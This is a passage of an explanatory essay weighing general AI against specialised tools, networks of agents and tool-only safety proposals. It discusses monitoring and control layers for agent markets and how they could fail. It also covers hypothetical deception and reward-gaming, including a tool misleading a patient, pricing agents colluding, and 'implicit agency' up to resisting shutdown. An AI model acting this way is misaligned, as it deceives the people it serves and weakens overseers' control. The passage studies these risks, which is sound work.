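Smith also noticed that dividing up work is profitable only if the market is large enough. The same applies to AI, as with the card network's fraud checks.

The last argument comes from sociology. Specialised occupations form professional bodies that set standards, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare these to the groups that maintain web standards. They also compare general AI to company towns, where one employer ran the shops, housing and schools, and couldn't run them all well. The company-town comparison is a better argument against one company supplying everything than against general models, since several rival companies could sell general models and a single company could own many narrow systems.

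### Saying exactly what a system must do

El-Mhamdi and colleagues emphasise specification most, which means defining precisely what a system does well and what it can't do safely. The simplest form is documentation, though they doubt that many people have read ChatGPT's. Programming languages allow stricter specifications. A programmer can declare that a function takes a date and returns a number, and the computer will reject code that breaks the declaration before it runs. Cryptographic methods may eventually let a developer prove that a model learned only from permitted data, without revealing the data. But such a proof can't show that a model was right to remove a particular post as hate speech.

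Some tasks are too complicated to specify. The EU's AI Act is 144 pages long and doesn't come close to formally defining acceptable AI. On other tasks, people disagree about the right output. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest specifying who decides and how, much as democracies use constitutions to set out how laws can be changed. In the WeBuildAI project, donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity itself all had a say in the rules for distributing donated food. Each participant could write down their preferences as a rule or let software learn them.

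This is a good reason to use a specialised system for a job with an exact right answer, such as calculating an insurance payment from a policy. It is a weaker reason to use one for translating text or drafting emails, because nobody can fully specify those tasks for a narrow system either. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that a tool too closely fitted to one setting may stop working when the setting changes.

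### A specialist that can learn anything

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI with the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define this as the ability to learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns something new, because nobody can test it on every possible task. They don't define "useful", although the breadth of the goal depends on which tasks count as useful.

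This sounds like a general system. Suppose a hospital buys a system that learns to read X-rays in one hour, check prescriptions in the next, and plan staff rotas in the third. Most people would call it general. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to that of François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, but they object to Chollet calling this general. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that LeCun expects machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which is what most people mean by AGI. LeCun told Manyika much the same, and said his objection is to the word "general".

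A developer could teach a general learner one job, stop it from learning anything else and sell it as a specialised system. If customers could keep teaching it, they would have something much closer to a general model, with a short delay before each new ability. Measuring only speed of learning hides part of this difference, because a system that knows nothing yet but can learn any task in an hour would score higher than one that has a thousand skills but needs a month to learn another. The faster learner could also pick up any harmful task within an hour if someone was able to teach it.

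For science, LeCun himself suggests pretraining a generic model on data from many sources, then fine-tuning it for a particular experiment. The fine-tuned model might still have broad abilities, as MedGemma does.

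## The case that general ability will come from networks of narrower systems

If specialised systems do much of the work, something has to connect them, and some researchers expect general ability to come from those connections. The network could do everything even though no single system in it could. Its safety would depend on how the systems interact as well as on what each can do.

### Comprehensive AI Services

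Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) presents an influential version of this idea. It describes a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources and then stops. Many people who worried about superintelligence in the 2010s had instead pictured a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become smarter.

Translation is Drexler's main example of how a system can have broad knowledge without taking a broad range of actions. The system receives a text, returns a translation, and stops. An excellent translation system might need a lot of knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but if developers train it for quality and efficiency, it will use its computation to apply that knowledge to the text.

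In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection, because the services it offers include developing new ones. If a customer wants something that no existing system does, services interpret the request, suggest designs, build and test the new system, and monitor it in use. The collection can grow to cover almost any task without containing a single system that does every task. Agents are just one of the products customers can order.

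Drexler argues that AI can gradually automate the parts of AI research that people still do, just as it can automate other human tasks. Progress could become extremely fast, but it would come from many tools improving one another rather than from one agent improving itself. A translation system, for example, doesn't need to contain the tools that built it. Since it stays fixed after release, its developer can test it thoroughly beforehand. Drexler still sees danger, because AI services could help criminals or make dangerous agents easier to build.

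The report came out just before large language models took off, and it didn't predict how general they would be. In practice, developers train a few general models and adapt them, while the report is easy to read as a forecast that they would train a new model for each task and automate the economy piece by piece. If automating any one task from scratch cost $1 trillion, companies would start with the most profitable tasks and might take decades to reach the rest. If instead a general model cost $999 billion and each adaptation cost $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but the next thousand together would cost only another $1 trillion, so many tasks would be automated at around the same time. A few companies would supply the base models, and a flaw in one model could spread to services throughout the economy.

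Drexler reviewed the report after four years of progress in language models and accepted that one general technology could provide many services. Drexler also thought that general agents looked easier to build than before. But developers were still adapting general models to particular jobs, and Drexler concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. That seems right, and Duke's Scout is a good example of a bounded service built on a general model. But Scout's limits come from the software and instructions around its model, whereas a translator of the kind Drexler first described could only translate.

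The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised other objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services could replace people in most difficult mental work well before a single system could do nearly all of it. But he argued that it is hard to make powerful services safe individually, or to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example was writing the comments themselves, which meant keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revising it along the way. It is hard to see how anyone could divide that between an understanding service and a writing service. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it may be more efficient to put those faculties in one system. Finally, something has to choose and combine services for each new job. This overseer would need to understand the world broadly and plan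 over long periods, so it might be the sort of general agent that Drexler thought unnecessary. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer could consist of bounded services. That reply depends on how well such a combination performs, which researchers have since started to measure.

### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies this idea to today's AI agents. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that AGI may first appear as a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs. Developers might assemble such a group deliberately, but Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned that one could form unplanned, as agents find each other and trade services.

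Its main example is a financial report, which four agents produce together:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, takes the request and asks Agent B for data.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends in those figures, using the news as context.
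5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that the group can do financial analysis although no member can. But the agents they describe differ mainly in their tools. A general model with a search engine, a document parser and somewhere to run code might write the same report alone.

The argument for using several agents is mostly economic. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best model became much cheaper, a specialised one might still cost less. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a market with countless specialised agents, in which developers put much of their effort into sending each task to the right agent.

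*Dr. MAS* (2026) provides some evidence for the savings. It describes a search team of three agents that all used a 7-billion-parameter model. When the researchers kept that model for the agent that checked the work and gave the other two a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost fell by 41.8% and performance stayed nearly the same. But the smaller model was also a general language model, so the result supports using cheaper agents more than it supports using narrower ones.

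Agents also need a common way to find and call each other. Standards such as Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, are meant to provide this. If every connection takes weeks of an engineer's time, the network will stay sparse. Tomašev and colleagues worry that if connecting agents takes almost no work, the network could grow faster than people can build safeguards for it.

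### Sudden improvements

A network could also improve abruptly if someone introduced a better orchestrator. Suppose a job requires ten handovers, and the orchestrator picks a suitable agent 80% of the time. If one bad choice ruins the job, the network succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An orchestrator that chose correctly 98% of the time would raise this to about 82% without any change to the other agents. These figures are invented, and the jump would be smaller if agents could recover from a bad choice.

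Tests of individual agents would miss this. The developer of Agent C would find no change in how well it reads documents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing groups of agents to see whether they routinely solve a wide range of tasks that no member can solve alone. They would also track which agents work together, since a stable, busy cluster might be the core of an emerging AGI. Some members of the network could be people, hired for narrow jobs by agents that set the goals.

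*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models mathematically how agents might settle into roles. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to go or defer. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gains 3. If only one goes, it gains 6 and the other gains 2. Agents that reliably take opposite roles average 4 points per round, compared with 2.5 if each tosses a coin.

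Each agent in the model has a record of its past behaviour, which other agents can read imperfectly. Taking a role strengthens the record, which makes the role easier for others to recognise next time. If this feedback is strong enough, it sustains itself and stable roles form. When there are many kinds of situation, roles may form one after another, or many may form at once without warning. A platform could tell which to expect by measuring how agents' records vary before any roles form. This would be a useful early warning, but it comes from theory and simulation, and real agents may not behave this way.

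### A market with safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade inside controlled markets with four layers of defence. The outermost layer is regulation, which would cover legal liability, insurance, international standards and limits on how much power one group of agents can acquire.

The main safeguards would be built into the design of the market. Agents would reach the outside world only through monitored channels. Each would have an identity tied to a legal owner and a registered role, such as data analyst, that determines which tools and data it can use. Before taking on risky work, an agent might have to deposit money, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for the trouble they cause others, such as a high fee for trying to fill a shared database with text that was 95% redundant. If activity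 spiked dangerously, automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading.

Each agent would also have to meet basic safety standards before joining. It would have to withstand attacks, run in its own sandbox and stop when told to, and overseers would need to be able to stop any work it had delegated. In the remaining layer, independent people and automated systems would monitor the agents, keeping some alarm thresholds secret so that agents couldn't learn to stay just below them.

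Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge serious problems with this. Agents are valuable because they affect the real world, but every channel that lets them do so could also let something dangerous out. People couldn't check every important action if there were millions. Anyone who took over the central infrastructure, including a group of agents, could switch off the safeguards or misuse them. The layers protect against each other's failures only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and a shared failure is more likely if the agents and the systems monitoring them are copies of one model.

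They still think that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because its parts have to interact in ways that outsiders can observe. This is plausible for agents that trade openly in a supervised market, but not for agents that work elsewhere or hide their messages. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) builds on the proposal and emphasises collusion. Pricing agents that each behave well in isolation can learn to keep prices high together, and an audit of any one agent wouldn't reveal it. The paper proposes a "governance graph", which sets out who can act, what overseers can observe, what consequences each action has and how evidence is recorded.

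### Do teams beat single agents?

The hypothesis holds only if groups of agents can do things that one agent can't. The largest controlled comparison here is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It tested single agents and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models and the same computing budget for each arrangement. In the first kind of team, an orchestrator directed the other agents. In the second, the agents debated as equals, and the third combined the two approaches. In the fourth, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers together. The table gives each team's score relative to a single agent's.

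| Task | Single agent's success rate | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

Across all of these, teams did 0.3% worse on average, but the results varied enormously. Teams helped most in financial analysis, which is also the example Tomašev and colleagues chose. One agent could study news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and an orchestrator then combined their findings.

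Planning in Minecraft doesn't divide into separate parts like this. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Their messages to each other used computation that the single agent could spend on the task.

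Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This fits the software and Minecraft results. But single agents scored below 45% on web research and command-line work, and adding more helped little, so teams seem to help only when there is room for improvement and the job divides well. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones will pass 45% on more of these tasks, which should weaken the case for teams on existing work, though people will also attempt harder jobs.

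Many other studies make teams look better than they are by giving them more computation than the single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. In results from Choi and colleagues, one run of a model scored 67.0% on average, a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, and asking the model five times and taking the most common answer, without debate, scored 74.7%. Across the nine studies, teams did about 4 percentage points worse than single-agent methods that could also take several samples or use a similar budget.

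*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Let C be everything a single agent can see, M the messages that team members write from C, and Y the correct answer. Since M is made from C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does, or in symbols, I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). If one agent reports a company's revenue but leaves out a footnote saying that half of it was a one-off payment, another agent can't recover the footnote from the message.

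This guarantee holds only if the single agent makes perfect use of what it sees. Real models can overlook things in long or messy documents, so a team that filters the material first may do better. Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams that had the same reasoning budget, using questions that require several facts. The single agents matched or beat the teams except when the budget was too small for useful reasoning. The margins were often small. With 500 tokens, the standard single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team 38.0%.

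The argument also assumes that one agent can have all the evidence. Suppose each of three agents holds one random digit, 0 or 1, and the task is to say whether the total is odd. Any two can only guess, but all three can be certain. Real organisations often hold separate evidence like this. A hospital and an insurer, for example, can't simply pool their records. This seems to be the best argument for networks, though agents still have to share the right things. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence between agents built on an open-weight model, their debates did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

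Fair comparisons between single agents and teams have given mixed results. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team with a planner, an executor and a critic only tied with one agent, even with two to three times the computation. But *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that well-tuned teams were more efficient than single agents at matched budgets. In *WybeCoder* (2026), which covers writing software with proofs of its correctness, dividing the work into smaller goals helped Gemini 3, but GPT-5 and two Claude models did better as a single sequential agent. Whether dividing the work helps can therefore depend on the model as well as the task.

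### Copies of one model

Many of these teams consist of copies of one general model, each given different instructions. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this, and think copies may coordinate more easily because their goals are less likely to conflict. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. In their simplified theory, the share of uncertainty that remains is at most (1 − α)ᴷ, where K is the number of distinct lines of reasoning and α is the chance that a new one supplies missing evidence. If α is 0.5, two agents that reason differently leave at most 25% of the uncertainty. Sixteen copies that all reason alike count as one line of reasoning, so they may leave 50%.

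The experiments used small open-weight models. Copies of a model also don't have to reason exactly alike. On one set of science questions, giving four agents different personas raised the accuracy of their majority vote from 79.4% to 85.7%. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also reports that teams drawn from three model families can benefit from a larger number of members than teams of copies can. In *AgentFugue* (2026), four different models shared their notes on long search tasks, and every model did better as the team grew.

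Mixing models doesn't always help, though. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models under an orchestrator, the teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams of the strong model alone. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) suggests one reason. A varied team did much better than a uniform one when a judge chose the best answer, but no better under majority voting. Variety produces better candidate answers, but the system still needs a way to recognise them, which brings back Ngo's point about the overseer.

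Kim and colleagues also found that, on web research, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This is some evidence against the idea that a better orchestrator alone would greatly improve a network. *Dr. MAS* provides some evidence for it, since its team did well with only one strong model at the top.

One way to test whether a network of copies supports the patchwork hypothesis is to give a single copy all the network's tools, data and computing budget. If it can do the same range of work, perhaps more slowly, the general ability was already in the model and the network only organised it. By this test, the financial-report team probably wouldn't support the hypothesis. A network that included a protein predictor, a manufacturer's private model of turbine failures and an insurer's records would be a better candidate, because a general model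 couldn't easily replace those parts.

Even if no new general ability emerged from the network, a thousand copies of one model could still collude or all make the same mistake at once, so people would need to test them as a group.

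## The case for building only tools, on grounds of safety

Supporters of tool AI think nobody should build general agents, or at least not yet, even if such agents turn out to be the most capable kind of AI. Their proposals differ in what they would leave out of an AI system to keep it safe.

### A map that doesn't drive

The idea goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was deciding whether to recommend a small institute that worked on AI risk. The institute expected someone to build an AGI that would reshape the world to maximise some goal, and it wanted to work out in advance which goal would be safe. Karnofsky put the chance that such an AGI would lead to catastrophe above 90%, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail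 when nobody can test them first.

Karnofsky preferred an AGI that would work like Google Maps. The program scores several routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, ask for another or ignore it. The program doesn't drive the car. More generally, a tool and an agent can begin with the same calculation and differ only in what comes next:

1. Both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
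2. The tool then explains that action to the user, with its likely effects and the alternatives. The agent carries it out.

If programmers can separate these steps, they can always choose to build the tool. Some people objected that a tool would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky answered that programmers could fix the data in advance and have the tool report what further data would help. Others expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites itself, and thought this would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky replied that programmers could stop the rewriting after a set number of rounds and have a better tool at the end.

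Karnofsky's proposed tool could be general-purpose, answering questions about any subject. It would be safe because it only answered questions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied a month later. LessWrong's *Tool AI*, a short history of the term, summarises the reply as a list of ways that tools are as hard to specify and make safe as agents. The most important one involves how a tool explains its recommendations. If a chess program recommends moving a pawn and the user asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. A useful tool has to choose a shorter answer, so its designers have to decide what makes one answer better than another.

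Suppose a tool's designers reward it for accurate predictions and cheap solutions. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that death is certain and close. The patient loses hope and dies, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the designers reward good outcomes instead, the tool may earn the most reward by telling the patient something false. Either way, the tool affects the world through the person who reads its answers.

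Yudkowsky also doubted that tools were the natural form of software. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs make trades without human approval, because getting it each time would be more trouble than it was worth.

Neither of them foresaw the general models that arrived a decade later. These models learned to predict text, without anyone writing down a goal for them to maximise, and at first they mostly answered questions. Karnofsky was therefore right that broad ability doesn't require much agency. But these models don't have the two separate steps he described. They produce text, and the same text can be advice to a person or a command to another program, depending on where the surrounding software sends it.

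### Three properties that are dangerous together

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the best-developed recent version of the proposal. It defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. These are close to the three axes of DeepMind's framework. Aguirre thinks the worst dangers arise when one system has all three, because it could then replace people outright and act in ways they couldn't predict or stop. Aguirre therefore proposes that developers leave out at least one.

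*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the same scheme. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be highly autonomous and intelligent, but the risk of people losing control to it would be negligible, because it could only drive.

Aguirre doesn't expect alignment research to make the full combination safe in time. AI companies hope to use each generation of AI to align the next. Aguirre compares this to a fern that persuades a six-year-old to look after it. The child writes instructions for a slightly older child, who does the same for an older one, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover might seem to work, but the company won't end up doing what the fern wants. Even if alignment did succeed, Aguirre would still worry about war and about a few companies or governments gaining enormous power.

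The proposed rules get stricter with each property a system has. Several of them include a safety case, a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
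| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, plus requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Over the computing cap | Banned until an international agreement raises the cap | Banned on the same terms |

AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, and a trading bot is strong only in autonomy. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality, because it wasn't as good as human experts and couldn't do much by itself. MuZero, a program that learned several games, is strong in generality and intelligence.

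Under these definitions, a system counts as autonomous if someone could easily make it carry out long tasks without supervision, even if its developer sells it as a chatbot. It counts as narrow only if its developer designed and trained it for a fixed, limited set of tasks. Duke's Scout wouldn't count as narrow just because of its instructions, and MedGemma probably wouldn't count as narrow either.

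*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that leading systems have since gained in all three properties. The best current agents probably belong in the table's fourth row, so the rules would now restrict products that people already use, which is politically much harder than preventing products that don't exist yet.

### Liability and computing limits

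Regulation takes years, so Aguirre would start with liability. In the United States, someone harmed by a product like this would ordinarily have to show that the developer was at fault. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems with all three properties, so the developer would pay for harm however careful it had been. Liability would also be joint and several, so if a developer and an operator were both responsible, the victim could recover the full amount from either. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a company to stop.

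Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, used little computation, or was reliably controllable. An approved auditor or agency would have to accept the evidence.

Aguirre would also cap computation at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Developers would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Any cluster of chips capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second would need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep working. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about four months to reach the registration threshold and about 32 years to reach the cap, so overseers would have plenty of warning.

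But a fixed cap would weaken as methods improved. Aguirre cites research in which the computation needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with general models, one that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in five years. To compensate, an international agency would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more companies.

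Aguirre returned to the subject in a 2026 essay series, *A Better Path for AI*. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a May 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast about the series, Aguirre criticises races to capture people's attention and emotional attachment, automate their work and build superintelligence. Aguirre again proposes purpose-built tools under human control as the alternative, supported by liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

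### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, wants to build AI that is general but not agentic. He and colleagues proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI", in 2025, and the nonprofit LawZero is developing it. LawZero's *Research* page divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have few affordances and no goals of its own.

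This takes more than withholding the ability to act, because ordinary training may create goals that nobody intended. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and people write in pursuit of many goals. Developers then reward answers that users approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the possible result "implicit agency", which can range from flattery to deception or resistance to being shut down. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry about a tool that picks its answers for their effect on the reader.

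LawZero has two main ways of avoiding it. One is to separate facts from claims in the training data. If a web page recommends a supplement for colds, an ordinary language model learns to write similar recommendations. Scientist AI would treat the page as evidence that someone recommended the supplement, and estimate separately whether it works.

The other is consequence invariance, which means training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. Suppose a predictor gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, and the bank then fails because depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money. If developers reward the predictor for being right, they teach it to make alarming forecasts that come true because people believe them. LawZero's training would reward only how well the system's hypotheses explain the data.

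LawZero offers a mathematical argument that this makes a dangerous predictor very unlikely. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. Suppose a harmful plan needed 20 false answers, and each had a 10% chance of being wrong in the way the plan required. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a system with a hidden goal would produce all 20 together, so the errors would not be independent and multiplying their probabilities would not be valid. The argument therefore depends on the assumptions that training gives the predictor no push towards coordinated errors and penalises them if they appear. LawZero has proposed experiments to test these assumptions.

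Bengio and Aguirre would remove different things:

| Proposal | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool | Carrying out actions | Generality and intelligence |
| Aguirre's tool AI | At least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Up to two of them, with regulation |
| Scientist AI | Goals, and most ways to act | Generality and intelligence |

Aguirre would allow a very good self-driving car, even though it has to act to be useful. Scientist AI wouldn't take actions such as driving, but its answers about biology might help someone make a weapon, and LawZero acknowledges that its safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse. A separate guardrail is supposed to withhold answers that are too risky.

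Under Aguirre's rules, Scientist AI would be strong in two of the three properties as long as it stayed passive. But someone could repeatedly ask it which action was most likely to achieve a goal and have a simple program carry out each answer. If that was easy to do, the system would count as strong in all three. The safety case for the predictor doesn't cover capable agents built on top of it, which LawZero is also working on. LawZero also wants to use the predictor to check other companies' agents and block harmful actions, so unlike Aguirre, it is not proposing a world without general agents.

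### Agents perform better

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools, partly because they are faster. If a person needs two minutes to approve each step of a 200-step job, the approvals alone take nearly seven hours.

Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem will learn more than one that has to accept whatever it is given. This applies even when the user only wants an answer. A model that can search the web and test its own code will usually answer a programming question better than one that can't.

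This has held up well as a forecast. Karnofsky expected tools to be the default because nearly all software in 2012 worked that way. General models first reached the public mainly as chatbots, but developers then worked hard to turn them into agents, and Aguirre notes that companies were calling 2025 the "year of the agent".

Unger and Narayanan, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, don't think the market has to push towards automation. They argue that complete automation is unpromising both technically and economically, and that computer scientists favour it partly out of habit. They say a small but growing number of businesses have turned to AI that works with people, after automation disappointed them. But they admit that theirs is a minority view. A market for collaborative AI also wouldn't stop other companies from building agents.

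Aguirre proposes making agents less profitable. Suppose an agent would earn a company $50 million a year more than a tool, but has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage. Under strict liability, the agent's expected cost is $100 million a year, so the company should sell the tool. But a company worth only $2 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected cost falls to $20 million and the agent becomes more profitable. This is a good reason to add personal liability for executives and approval before training, as Aguirre does.

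So Branwen's argument defeats any plan that relies on developers to choose tools voluntarily. Enforced rules could still work, but the better agents get, the more people give up by forgoing them and the harder others will try to get round the rules.

### Dangerous specialists

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out that specialised systems can be dangerous too. A system that could only design viruses would be very narrow, but might still help someone kill millions of people.

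Aguirre's tiers don't handle this case well. If the virus-designing system needed a person to operate it, it would be strong in only one of the three properties, intelligence. Its developer could train it without telling anyone, and the authorities might not examine it until just before release. Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are harmless. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger and calls for strict limits on releasing powerful systems to the public. But the three properties mainly indicate how likely people are to lose control of a system, so regulators would need a separate test for how much damage its users could do with it.

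Carlsmith also argues that a coordinated set of specialists can act as one general agent, as in the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Aguirre, however, favours combining tools into larger systems that are general and highly capable, provided that no single part is close to AGI and people can monitor how the parts work together, so that the system stays under human control.

The computing cap would cover some networks without that control, because it counts every model that contributes to an output. A thousand specialists that each used 10¹⁷ operations per second on a shared job would together reach the cap. A smaller network might stay under the cap and still be a capable general agent.

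Regulators could deal with this by applying the three tests to the whole system, but the system could be hard to find if its parts belonged to different companies and worked together only for one job. Carlsmith's points therefore refute the simple rule that narrow systems are safe. A broader set of rules could still work, though it would require much more monitoring.

### Proving that a system is narrow

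An inspector can show that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it. Showing that it lacks one is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of tasks to try.

Aguirre wants developers of autonomous tools to guarantee limits on what the tools can do. A guarantee would consist of a number, such as the probability of a failure, and a reason to believe it. Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 requests outside its job and it carries out none of them. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which could still mean up to about 1,000 failures in a million such requests. This estimate also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and an attacker will look for ones that don't.

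Mathematical proof would be stronger. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will help them prove, for example, that a person can always shut a complex system down. But a property has to be defined before anyone can prove it, and "a person can shut it down" is easier to define than "it can't do anything except radiology".

Narrowly designed systems are easier to check. A credit-scoring model can only output a number, and inspectors can see that a protein model learned only from proteins. Narrowing a general model after training is less dependable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes many ways to limit autonomy, generality or intelligence, but warns that methods for avoiding hazardous abilities aren't always reliable or competitive.

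For now, this probably defeats any version of the proposal that lets a developer narrow a general model and then claim the exemption for narrow systems. A version that exempts only systems built narrow from the start could still work, but developers could then no longer save money by adapting a general model.

It is also hard to guarantee that a model will stay passive, especially if its weights are open. Even if the developer releases a model that only answers questions, someone else can add a program that acts on the answers.

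### Rivals who don't stop

A company that sells only tools may lose its customers to one that sells agents, and a government that gives up AGI may fear that a rival will use it to gain a military advantage. Aguirre agrees that no company or country can easily stop alone. He wants the United States and China to each decide independently not to build superintelligence, and then to negotiate an agreement that both can verify.

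Aguirre thinks governments might agree to give up the race to AGI mainly because AGI would take power away from whoever built it. He makes this argument at greater length in *Control Inversion*, which the newsletter Import AI (2025) covered. If governments believe it, giving up the race is in their own interest, and the agreement only has to reassure them that others have stopped too. If they expect to control AGI, stopping looks like a sacrifice and they have a strong reason to cheat. Whether a tools-only agreement is feasible therefore depends heavily on what governments believe about alignment.

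Cheating would at least be difficult to hide. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Chipmakers could build a secret key into each chip to let it sign messages, which would help establish its location. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 km from the computer that requested it. Chipmakers could also design chips to stop working unless an overseer kept renewing their permission.

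Aguirre admits that major powers have seldom been kept from a technology they badly wanted, though they have sometimes chosen not to develop one, such as genetically engineered soldiers. Competition seems to make the proposal unworkable for a company or country acting alone. Whether an agreement between the countries that matter could overcome that competition depends mostly on how much inspection they will accept.

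### What people would give up

Aguirre thinks that tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. Many of the best systems for recognising speech or modelling scientific data are already narrow, and medical researchers could use better tools without being replaced. Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". Tools would also bring problems, including scams, lost jobs and personalised manipulation, and Aguirre is unsure whether people can manage them.

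The argument for forgoing AGI's benefits for now is that people can build it later, but may be unable to undo a catastrophe if they rush. Aguirre thinks almost everyone would still get those benefits eventually, but people who die in the meantime would not.

Whether to delay AGI depends largely on how much the delay would reduce the risk of human extinction, and a rough calculation gives a threshold. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AGI would prevent a third of those deaths. Waiting ten years to build it would then lead to 200 million deaths that AGI could have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the wait would save more lives than were lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Counting future generations would make the required reduction much smaller. Better tools would also lower it, because they could prevent some of the 200 million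 deaths during the wait. But someone who thinks AGI would be safe anyway, or that ten more years of research wouldn't make it any safer, has no reason to accept the delay.

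## Which performs better, and at what cost

How much people would lose by giving up general models depends on how much better those models perform than specialised ones. So far, general models usually do better at answering open-ended questions in words. Specialised systems tend to do better at predicting measurements, or at sorting cases into one organisation's own categories. But many of the specialised systems in these comparisons started out as general models, so their better results are partly due to general training.

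### Medical assistants

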